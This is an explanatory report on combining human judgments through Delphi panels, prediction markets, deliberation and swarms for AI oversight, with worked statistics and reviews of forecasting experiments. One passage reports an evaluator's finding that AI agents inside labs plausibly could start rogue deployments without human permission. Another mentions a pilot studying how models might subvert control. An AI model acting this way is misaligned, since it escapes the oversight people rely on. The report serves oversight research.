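# Delphi panels, prediction markets, deliberation and swarms as sources of human judgment for AI oversight

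## Four ways to combine human judgments, and what AI oversight needs from them

An aggregation mechanism is a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one answer, such as a jury vote or the average of several doctors' estimates of a patient's chances. These procedures matter most where measurement is not enough, as is often the case in AI oversight. Overseers have to decide whether a system is safe enough, whether it performs as its developer claims and whether it behaves as it should, and much of what they rely on is opinion. An oversight input is a judgment used to make such a decision.

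Delphi panels, prediction markets, structured deliberation and real-time swarm platforms are four ways to get such a judgment from a group. They differ mainly in how much members learn about each other's views before committing to their own, and in what, if anything, members lose by being wrong.

### Where human judgment enters AI oversight

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and people then have to decide what the scores mean. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of three models, OpenAI treated all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that none reached its High threshold in AI self-improvement. The scores themselves also depend partly on judgment. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, ran its suite of software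 tasks on the flagship of that family, the result depended heavily on choices the evaluators had to make.

People who have read the same evidence can still disagree about a threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, including the section on AI that automates AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

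METR also spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

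Since autumn 2026 some outside evaluators have worked inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors.

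The access at OpenAI is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for one of the four assessors. Transluce gets six weeks on site with access to a few models and some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

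However much access evaluators have, a small team ends up reading a large, incomplete body of evidence and giving a verdict. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not the means to make them highly robust. "Plausibly" was the evaluators' judgment rather than a measurement. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

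One response is to ask more people, with different ties, but that only helps if they are asked well. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey on the use of its models, and METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

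Risk estimates need human judgment for a different reason: the data do not exist. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. To turn the score into an estimate, an analyst lays out a chain of events. For example, a developer releases a model that writes convincing phishing messages, criminals adapt it, existing defences miss the new attack, and the attackers get into critical infrastructure. Each step needs a probability, but few steps have a historical record, and the whole chain cannot be tested realistically. So analysts ask experts for the probabilities, and Touzet and colleagues recommend using formal protocols such as Delphi. Demand for such estimates is likely to grow, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls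 on its signatories to model systemic risks.

Developers have also asked members of the public how AI models should behave. Expertise matters less for this question because the disagreement is often about what people want.

### Four types of question

These uses require very different things from a mechanism, and the most important difference is whether anyone will ever find out who was right.

A near-term question is one whose answer will be known soon enough to score the people who forecast it. An example is "Will any model released by the end of March pass this cybersecurity test?" In April somebody rules on what happened, which is called the question's resolution. The organiser can then reward the accurate forecasters and give their next answers more weight.

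The answer to a long-run question comes too late for that, or never comes. One example is "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2060?" Another is "Would this attack have failed without the model's help?", because nobody can rerun history without the model. A track record on near-term questions may help show whom to trust on long-run ones, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

A costly-to-check claim is one that somebody could verify, but verifying every claim like it would take too much work. Developers' safety claims are often of this type. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators verify or falsify such claims. Its pilot, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), commits six people for four months to examining how OpenAI's models might subvert attempts to align or control them. A group judgment that takes less work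 could help to choose which claims to examine this thoroughly. If the organiser fully checks a random sample of the claims, the group's judgments can also be scored against the results.

A value question, such as "Should a model give frank medical advice to a teenager?", asks what a system ought to do and has no agreed correct answer. Because accuracy has no clear meaning for such a question, trust in a mechanism has to rest on something else, such as who took part and whether they understood the trade-offs.

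A real decision usually involves several types of question. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible system in which regulators compare a developer's modelled risk with a tolerance threshold that society has set in advance. The modelled risk is an estimate that mostly answers long-run questions, while the threshold is a value judgment, which they leave to democratic deliberation. A panel asked only "Is this model safe enough?" has to judge the risk and the threshold together, and nobody can tell afterwards whether two panellists disagreed about the danger or about how much danger to accept.

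### The mechanisms

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi panel in the 1950s. Each member anonymously gives an estimate and reasons. An organiser circulates a summary of the group's answers and reasons, the members estimate again, and the rounds continue until the answers settle or time runs out. Members are anonymous so that their arguments count for more than their rank. The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that adds a discussion between two private estimates.

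In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a contract that pays one dollar if a given candidate wins an election. If it trades at 30 cents, people can read the price as a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. When there are few traders, an automated market maker (a formula that always quotes a price) can take the other side of each trade. The closest alternative to a market is a prediction poll, in which forecasters state probabilities directly and receive accuracy scores, and their answers are combined statistically.

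Structured deliberation is discussion under set rules on who takes part, what they read and how the organisers record the result. Examples include a few scientists going through a research paper together and an assembly of citizens hearing evidence over several weekends. The output may be a vote, a revised set of estimates or a written recommendation.

A swarm platform is software that lets a group move towards one answer in real time. Members might each pull a shared marker across a screen towards the option they prefer, adjusting as it moves. They see and react to one another throughout, which is the opposite of submitting sealed estimates.

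### Why combining works

Atanasov and colleagues give two reasons for expecting a crowd to do well. People hold different pieces of information, which aggregation can bring together, and their judgments contain random error, some of which cancels out. The cancelling has an exact form. Call the individual estimates $x_1$ to $x_n$, their average $m$ and the true value $t$. Then:

$$(m - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - m)^2$$

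The squared error of the group's average estimate equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. This follows from writing each person's error $x_i - t$ as $(x_i - m) + (m - t)$, where $x_i$ is the person's estimate, $t$ is the true value and $m$ is the group's average, then squaring and averaging over the group. The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average sum to zero.

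Suppose three people estimate 40, 50 and 90, and the true value is 55. Their average is 60, so the group is off by 5 and its squared error is 25. The individual errors are 15, 5 and 35, and their squares (225, 25 and 1,225) average 491.7. The estimates lie 20, 10 and 30 away from 60, and the squares of those distances (400, 100 and 900) average 466.7. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 25, the group's squared error.

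Since the spread can never be negative, the group's average answer can never have a larger squared error than its members have on average. This holds arithmetically for any group on any question with a numerical answer. But the average may be no closer than the best member's answer. Here, the person who said 50 was exactly as close as the group, so anyone who could have identified that person beforehand would have gained nothing by consulting the other two. More disagreement also doesn't necessarily make the group more accurate. If the third person says 120 instead of 90, the spread rises to 1,266.7, but the average individual error rises to 1,491.7, and the group's squared error rises from 25 to 225.

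### Shared error and herding

In the example the errors fell on both sides of the truth. Often they do not, because people read the same reports and trained in the same places. Let each judge's error have variance $s^2$, and let the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of the average of $n$ judgments is then:

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. The first stays put however many people join. With 100 judges and $r = 0.2$, the bracket comes to 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, and since $n$ independent judges would give $1/n$, the panel is worth 1/0.208, or about five independent judges. The same calculation for other panels gives:

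| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 judges to 10,000 adds almost nothing, while lowering the correlation to 0.05 more than triples the value of the original 100. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula covers only scatter. If all the judges lean the same way, for example because a benchmark overstates every model's ability, that bias adds to the error and averaging doesn't reduce it.

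Correlated errors look like a serious problem in AI oversight. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research. Outside forecasters who work from the published version all lack that evidence, so adding a few people who have seen it may improve a forecast more than adding a thousand who have not.

Herding, in which people follow others' answers instead of their own information, raises the correlation further because errors become shared. If everyone in the three-estimate example moves halfway towards the group average, the estimates become 50, 55 and 75. The average is still 60 and the group's squared error is still 25, but the spread drops from 466.7 to 116.7, so the group looks much more certain without being more accurate. If instead the person who said 90 is senior and confident, and the other two move halfway towards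 that figure, the estimates become 65, 70 and 90. The average rises to 75 and the squared error to 400.

Herding is only one reason people change their minds. They may also learn from a good argument, and the group's judgment may improve as a result. Communication spreads both information and mistakes, and much of the case for or against each of the four mechanisms depends on which effect is larger. Laboratory experiments have measured both.

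### Accuracy, calibration and manipulation

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a model will pass a test, and it does. A pass counts as 1, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the model had failed, the outcome would have counted as 0 and the score would have been 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25 each time.

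A lower score is better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

Some studies use the 0-to-1 scale above. Others, including work by Atanasov and colleagues, add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so their scores run from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, this doubles every score. The 70% forecast gets 0.18 (0.09 for "pass" and 0.09 for "fail"), and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5. A score of 0.20 is therefore only slightly better than always saying 50% on the 0-to-1 scale, but quite good on the 0-to-2 scale.

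Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make them useful. Somebody who knows that a third of models pass a test, and says 33% for every model, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a strong model from a weak one, an ability called discrimination. Atanasov and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination separately for teams of superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and teams of ordinary forecasters. Calibration error was almost identical, at 0.009 for the superforecasters and 0.008 for the ordinary forecasters. The superforecasters discriminated better (0.44 against 0.37), which accounts for their better Brier score (0.18 against 0.25 on the 0-to-2 scale).

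Manipulation means taking part in order to move the group's answer rather than to inform it. A developer's employee who sits on a risk panel and gives a low figure to avoid a delay is manipulating the panel. An employee who sincerely believes that figure is not, even if the figure is wrong. How much damage a manipulator can do depends on the mechanism. On a panel of 20 that takes a plain average, one member who says 10% instead of 90% lowers the result by four percentage points; if the panel takes the median, the result may hardly move. In a market, the manipulator needs money instead of a seat, and on a near-term question stands to lose that money when the contracts pay out. Long-run questions lack this protection because no score or bet is settled soon enough to penalize a false answer.

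## Laboratory experiments on groups that see each other's answers

Researchers test whether communication spreads more information or more mistakes by giving groups questions with known answers. They record each person's independent answer, let the members interact, and check whether the group's answer moved towards the truth. Some of the best-known results seem to contradict each other, largely because the experimenters let people interact in very different ways.

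### Four methods on the same ten questions

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first test of prediction markets against meetings and Delphi panels. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups for each of the four methods. Every group estimated the same ten percentages. For example, students were told that 4.1% of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and were asked to estimate the percentage in 2000.

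The face-to-face groups sat round a table and agreed on an answer. Members of the nominal groups wrote down private estimates before and after talking, much as in the IDEA protocol. Delphi members sat at separate computers and gave two rounds of estimates, seeing everyone's figures and comments in between. The researchers took the median of the final estimates as the answer for the nominal and Delphi groups. In the market groups, students traded with play money through an automated market maker, and the last price counted as the group's answer. Traders had no way to explain why they were buying or selling.

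Delphi came out best and face-to-face meetings worst, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. All figures here are in percentage points:

| Method | Average error | Improvement on members' own first estimates | Improvement on the simple average of those estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 |
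| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 | not measured | not measured |

Most of the improvement came from averaging, which needs no interaction at all. An organiser who had collected the Delphi members' first estimates and averaged them would have got roughly 3 of the 3.6 points. Delphi's extra half point was statistically significant, while the extra gains from nominal groups and markets were not. (The market improvements come from only six groups, because the traders in the other five gave no estimates beforehand.)

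Delphi was significantly more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and significantly less accurate on none. The markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three questions and significantly more accurate on none. Nominal groups were significantly more accurate than meetings on one question and significantly less accurate on another. Thirty such comparisons would produce one or two significant results by chance alone, so the result on any single question is weak evidence.

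The students preferred methods that let them talk. They rated nominal groups most favourably on seven of eight attributes, and prediction markets worst on six and second worst on the other two. Traders found their method by far the hardest to take part in. Delphi members reported the most disagreement but also had the most confidence in their group's answers. These attitudes can affect accuracy. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* (Graefe, 2009) found that people revised the result they were given more often when it came from a market than when it came from another method, and that their revisions made the market's result less accurate.

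The task favored meetings. Participants were unlikely to have special knowledge of these percentages, so a market had little scattered information to pool. They also had no boss in the room to defer to and nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The incentives also differed, since traders earned money for beating others in their own group and everyone else earned it for their group's accuracy. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse where members held different information or differed in rank, as they often do in AI oversight. The experiment therefore gives a weak reason to prefer Delphi when everyone has the same general knowledge, and very little evidence about questions on which a few people know much more than the rest.

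Earlier experiments also favoured Delphi over meetings. Graefe and Armstrong report that Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of Delphi experiments found Delphi more accurate than unstructured groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Graefe and Armstrong excluded two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced the count to three studies for Delphi and one against, still with two ties. This is decent evidence that Delphi usually does no worse than a meeting, but the count doesn't account for the size of the studies or show how much better Delphi is.

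### How a cascade starts

Delphi members commit to a private estimate before they see anyone else's. If people instead answer in turn and see the earlier answers, the group can fail to use most of its information even if everyone acts sensibly. This happens in an information cascade, where everyone after some point repeats the earlier answers whatever their own evidence. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in the 1990s with an urn game.

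Urn A holds two red balls and one blue. Urn B holds one red and two blue. The experimenter secretly picks one of the urns at random. Each player in turn draws a ball, looks at it privately, puts it back and tells everyone "A" or "B". Correct guesses earn money. Suppose the game goes like this:

1. The first player draws red. Red is twice as likely to come from urn A, so the chance of A is now 2/3 and she says "A". Everyone can work out that she drew red.
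2. The second player also draws red and says "A". If he had drawn blue, the two balls would have cancelled out and left the chances even. Assume that a player in that position goes with his own ball. Then everyone can work out what he drew as well.
3. The third player draws blue. She knows of two reds and one blue, so she says "A" even though her own ball points to B.
4. The fourth player realises that the third would have said "A" whatever she drew, so her guess tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says "A". So does everyone after him.

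The third player's calculation is:

$$P(A \mid \text{red, red, blue}) = \frac{(2/3)^2 (1/3)}{(2/3)^2 (1/3) + (1/3)^2 (2/3)} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Two balls have now settled the group's answer, and later players add no information. If the urn is really B, the first two players both draw red with probability 1/9 and both draw blue with probability 4/9. If their balls differ, they cancel out, and the next two players start over. Wrong cascades are therefore a quarter as likely as right ones, so one cascade in five is wrong, however many people play. If 101 players wrote down their guesses in secret instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand games.

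Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them. Each follower gains, because a player in a cascade is right four-fifths of the time, compared with two-thirds for a player who relies only on their own ball. But following hurts the group, because the followers' own evidence never reaches anyone else.

Sealed guesses prevent this, and so does having players announce the colour of their ball along with their guess, since later players can then count every ball. Real-time swarms have neither protection by default.

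Market prices can cascade too. In *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) describe traders who assume that a price movement reflects new information and react to it, prompting other traders to react in turn. They argue that Delphi guards against this because panellists give reasons, so others can see what the group has already taken into account. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and they thought Delphi was "greatly under-utilized".

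### Numbers without reasons

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested a milder kind of influence, in which participants answered at the same time without speaking. The participants were 144 students in Zurich, 12 to a session. Each sat in a cubicle and gave five successive answers to each of six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. Between rounds, the students saw no answers for two of the questions, the average of all 12 answers for another two, and every answer for the remaining two. They earned money for accurate estimates in every round, but agreeing with others earned nothing in itself.

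Seeing other people's answers pulled the estimates together without significantly reducing the group's error. By the averaging formula, if the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) makes this point and cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirmed it. As in the urn game, seeing others' answers helped individuals but not the group.

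Social influence made the group's range of opinion less reliable. Lorenz and colleagues ranked the 12 estimates and measured how far from the middle they had to go in both directions to enclose the truth. With social influence, they had to go about one person further on each side. The students also became more confident. An overseer who received only the final answers would have seen a narrower range and more confident respondents, although the group's estimate was no better.

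How far this applies elsewhere is less certain. Most students guessed low and a few guessed enormously high, so the ordinary average was a poor guide. The first estimates of the number of murders averaged 838, while the true figure was 198. The researchers therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less influence and came to 174. But they had shown the students the ordinary average, which pulled low guesses upwards. Lorenz and colleagues think this is why the group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. Becker argues that the experiment was also too small to detect a real improvement.

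Showing people all the answers rather than only the average may not make much difference to accuracy. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved similarly in both cases.

### Who has influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied whose answers each participant could see. They recruited people online, placed them in networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants first answered alone. Then, twice, they saw the average answer of their neighbours in the network and could revise their own.

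In the decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours. In the centralised networks, one person saw the average of the other 39, and those 39 saw only that one person's answer. There were 13 trials of each kind, plus eight control groups whose members revised without seeing anyone's answers. The errors of the group averages, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers, were:

| Network | Before influence | After influence |
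|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person pulling towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person pulling away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control (no influence) | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The central person moved the group toward the correct answer in 30 of the 57 tasks, little better than chance. It would have been hard to choose a better one in advance, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on another.

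A simple model gives a sense of how much power the central person had. Suppose each person moves from a first answer $x_i$ to

$$x_i' = a_i x_i + (1 - a_i)\,\bar{x}_{N(i)}$$

where $\bar{x}_{N(i)}$ is the average answer of their neighbours and $a_i$ is the weight they put on their own answer. More than 80% of the first revisions fit this pattern, with an average $a_i$ of 0.63. If everyone uses that weight in a decentralised network, each person's first answer still counts for 1/40 of the group's average (2.5%), because everyone passes on as much influence as they give up. In the centralised network, the central person's answer gets a weight of 0.37 from each of the 39 others and 0.63 from its owner. Dividing the total by 40 gives about 38%. A single round has given one person more than a third of the say.

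With equal weights, influence in a decentralised network would not change the group's average. The average moved towards the truth because people whose estimates were further from the truth tended to revise more, even after the researchers allowed for how far those estimates were from their neighbours'. In the earlier example, the three estimates are 40, 50 and 90, and the truth is 55. If the people who said 40 and 90 move halfway to the average of 60, and the person who said 50 does not move, the new estimates are 50, 50 and 75. The average falls from 60 to 58.3, and its squared error falls from 25 to about 11.

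The group benefited modestly in these experiments. Individual error fell much more, from 0.99 to 0.76. Across the published trial results, the group's error fell by an average of about 0.10 on questions that asked for percentages, but only about 0.04 on those that asked for open-ended quantities such as calories or coins. The Zurich questions were also open-ended, so the two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest.

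This gives Delphi organisers a reason to circulate everyone's answers with equal prominence. If the summary dwells on one eminent panellist, the panel starts to resemble the centralised network. Running many rounds may also add little. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which groups of six estimated proportions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median individual error was 11.9 before people saw any other answers, 10.0 after they saw them once and 9.8 after they saw them twice.

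### Separate groups that talk

People in the Zurich and network experiments could exchange only numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, let participants debate their answers. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members each answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

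Only 280 groups handed in complete answers from all five members. Averaging the agreed answers of four of these groups gave 49% less error than averaging all 1,400 members' first answers. Time to think again doesn't explain this, since error on the undiscussed questions fell by less than 3%. Leaving out the incomplete groups may have biased the result, because the groups that filled in every sheet may have been unusually well organised. But the researchers repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 20 groups of five students, and the average of four groups' answers was again more accurate than the average first answer of the entire Buenos Aires audience.

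This result required several groups. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten independent first answers. Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, as seeing other people's numbers had done in Zurich, but moved them further apart between groups because each discussion developed differently. Averaging across groups could then cancel some of the errors that members of the same group had come to share.

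Navajas and colleagues tested this by changing whose revised answers they averaged. Averaging answers from people who were each in a different group gave 26% less error, on average, than averaging the same number of answers from whole groups. The average revised answer of five people from five different groups was more accurate than the average first answer of the entire audience. This suggests that an organiser with 20 experts might do better with four separate panels of five than with one panel of 20, although the study did not compare small groups with one large discussion.

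It is less clear what the groups did in their minute of discussion. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and none was as accurate as the real groups. The students in the laboratory said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, but nobody had recorded the conversations.

*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) filled that gap by repeating the experiment in online chatrooms, with 500 people in 125 groups of four. In this version, even single groups' agreed answers tended to beat the average of their members' first answers, with a normalised error of 0.72 compared with 1.18. The groups had five minutes per question instead of one, which may have helped. According to the paper, other teams had already replicated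 the original finding in several settings.

The researchers used the transcripts to distinguish groups that combined their initial numbers from groups that worked out a new answer. Suppose four people think the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They can average the middle two and get 350. Or they can reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building, with about 3.5 metres per storey, and again get 350. Groups that did more step-by-step estimation tended to be more accurate, although its correlation with error was weak (−0.20).

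To test whether the reasoning caused the accuracy, the researchers randomly assigned 30 groups to break the problem into steps and 30 to share and combine their numbers. The groups that broke the problem down had slightly lower error, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). In a further experiment with 160 people, those who broke problems down in groups improved more than those who did so alone. Exchanging reasons therefore seems to help, at least on quantities that people can split into familiar parts.

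### When influence helps and when it misleads

These experiments also measured different things. Lorenz and colleagues tested whether a group of 12 became a better guide after its members saw each other's estimates, and found that it mostly became more confident. Becker and colleagues measured where the average estimate of 40 people ended up, which depended on whether any one person had outsized influence. In Buenos Aires, the gain came from combining the results of independent discussions. All three results are compatible with a simple account in which influence helps when better-informed people change others' estimates more than their own, and when the errors it creates stay within one group.

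Researchers disagree about how much a network's structure affects the accuracy of the group. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of network structure depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already argued from a mathematical model that whether influence helps is "ill-defined" as a general question, because the answer depends on how accurate and diverse the group is to begin with.

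The Zurich data show why. When most people guess low and a few guess very high, moving towards the average can bring the typical person closer to the truth. If most people had already been near the truth, the same few high guesses would have moved them away from it. An organiser usually can't tell which situation a panel is in, but can at least keep the sealed first estimates and compare them with the final ones. If the range has shrunk but nobody has offered a new argument, the panel probably hasn't learned much.

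*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of Delphi on questions with a single answer that people could deduce. Even on these questions, social influence was substantial, and groups easily went wrong when a question suggested a compelling but false answer. A high benchmark score could mislead an oversight panel in the same way if it seemed to prove a capability that the model lacked. The experimenters also rewarded participants for honestly answering "I am not sure", and those who started out unsure learned more from the others than those who started out confidently wrong.

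## The intelligence forecasting tournament: prediction markets against polled teams

Graefe and Armstrong's laboratory markets had about five traders each, betting on facts already on record. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence services, sponsored a far larger test on future events. The winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, had between 1,000 and 3,000 forecasters a season. It ran prediction markets and prediction polls on the same questions, in the largest parallel test of the two mechanisms.

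The tournament had four seasons of about nine months, with 482 questions on geopolitics, economics and public health. All were near-term, and half resolved within 82 days. According to Atanasov and colleagues, the volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree, sat about two hours of tests and took an hour of training. Anyone who made 25 forecasts in a season got a gift certificate worth $150 to $250, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a public leaderboard, and the best were promoted.

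Traders started with $10,000 in play money and bought contracts that paid $100 if an event happened and nothing if it didn't. In the polls, people entered probabilities and could revise them daily until the question closed. Some worked alone, while others worked in teams whose members could share information but still gave individual forecasts.

### Two ways to run a market

The project's first markets were continuous double auctions, in which traders deal with one another by posting bids (the most they will pay) and asks (the least they will accept). A trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. If the best bid for a contract on a ceasefire is $42 and the best ask is $50, nobody trades. If the last sale was three weeks ago at $46, the market's forecast is still 46%, even if everyone has since changed their mind. A busy market corrects this within minutes, but one with only a handful of traders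 may not.

The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) for markets with few traders. It is an automated market maker whose price depends on how many shares it has already sold:

$$\text{price}_{\text{yes}} = \$100 \times \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b} + e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}}$$

Here $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold so far, and $b$ sets how slowly the price moves. The project used $b = 250$. On a new question both quantities are zero and the price is $50. If somebody then buys 100 "yes" shares, the "yes" term becomes $e^{100/250}$, or 1.492, and the price rises to 1.492/2.492 of $100, or $59.87.

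The buyer pays a little more for each share than for the one before. The total bill is the change in a cost function whose slope is the price:

$$C = \$100 \times b \ln\left(e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b} + e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}\right)$$

For these 100 shares the cost rises by $5,497, an average of $54.97 a share. (Atanasov and colleagues print $55.02, a difference too small to matter.)

The name comes from what happens at settlement. A trader who moves the price from $p_0$ to $p_1$, written as probabilities, and holds the shares until the question resolves makes a profit of

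$$\$100 \times b\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} \ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \$100 \times b\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

The buyer in the example gains $4,503 or loses $5,497. These amounts are differences between logarithmic scores. Like the Brier score, they reward people for reporting the probability they believe, so a trader's expected profit is highest when they move the price to that probability.

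The sponsor pays for this service by covering the market maker's losses. If the price starts at $50, the most the market maker can lose on a yes-or-no question is $100 × $b$ ln 2, which is $17,329 at $b = 250$. These losses were in play money, so they cost the sponsor nothing. If contracts paid one real dollar, the sponsor could lose up to $173 per question, which is cheap for an organisation that wants a forecast on something few people trade.

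A smaller $b$ lets each trader move the price further. At 250, a trader who put an entire starting balance of $10,000 into a new question could move its price only from $50 to about $66. This limits the damage one confident trader can do, but it also limits how much one well-informed trader can improve the price, so prices may stay too close to 50%.

In season 3 the project ran both designs at once and randomly assigned 664 traders to the double auction and 679 to the LMSR. Over 147 questions the average Brier score was 0.245 for the double auction and 0.211 for the LMSR (p = 0.024). Both markets attracted about 300 orders per question, so the LMSR's greater accuracy did not come from more trading. The double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after questions opened, and the two markets were almost equally accurate just before questions resolved. Hanson's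 theory predicts this pattern, although the link with trader numbers was weak (a correlation of 0.17) and Atanasov and colleagues looked for it only after seeing the overall result.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper from the same project, found that team polls significantly beat prediction markets, but those markets were double auctions. The markets did worse when the answer was still months away, and the gap had roughly vanished in the last few weeks. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that traders prefer to put their money and attention into questions that will pay out soon. If so, double auctions are weakest when the answer is far off, which is when an overseer most wants early warning.

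### Turning many forecasts into one

Unlike a market, which produces its own combined forecast, a poll produces hundreds of separate numbers that the project had to decide how to combine. It combined them in three steps, with settings it chose by testing them on earlier seasons.

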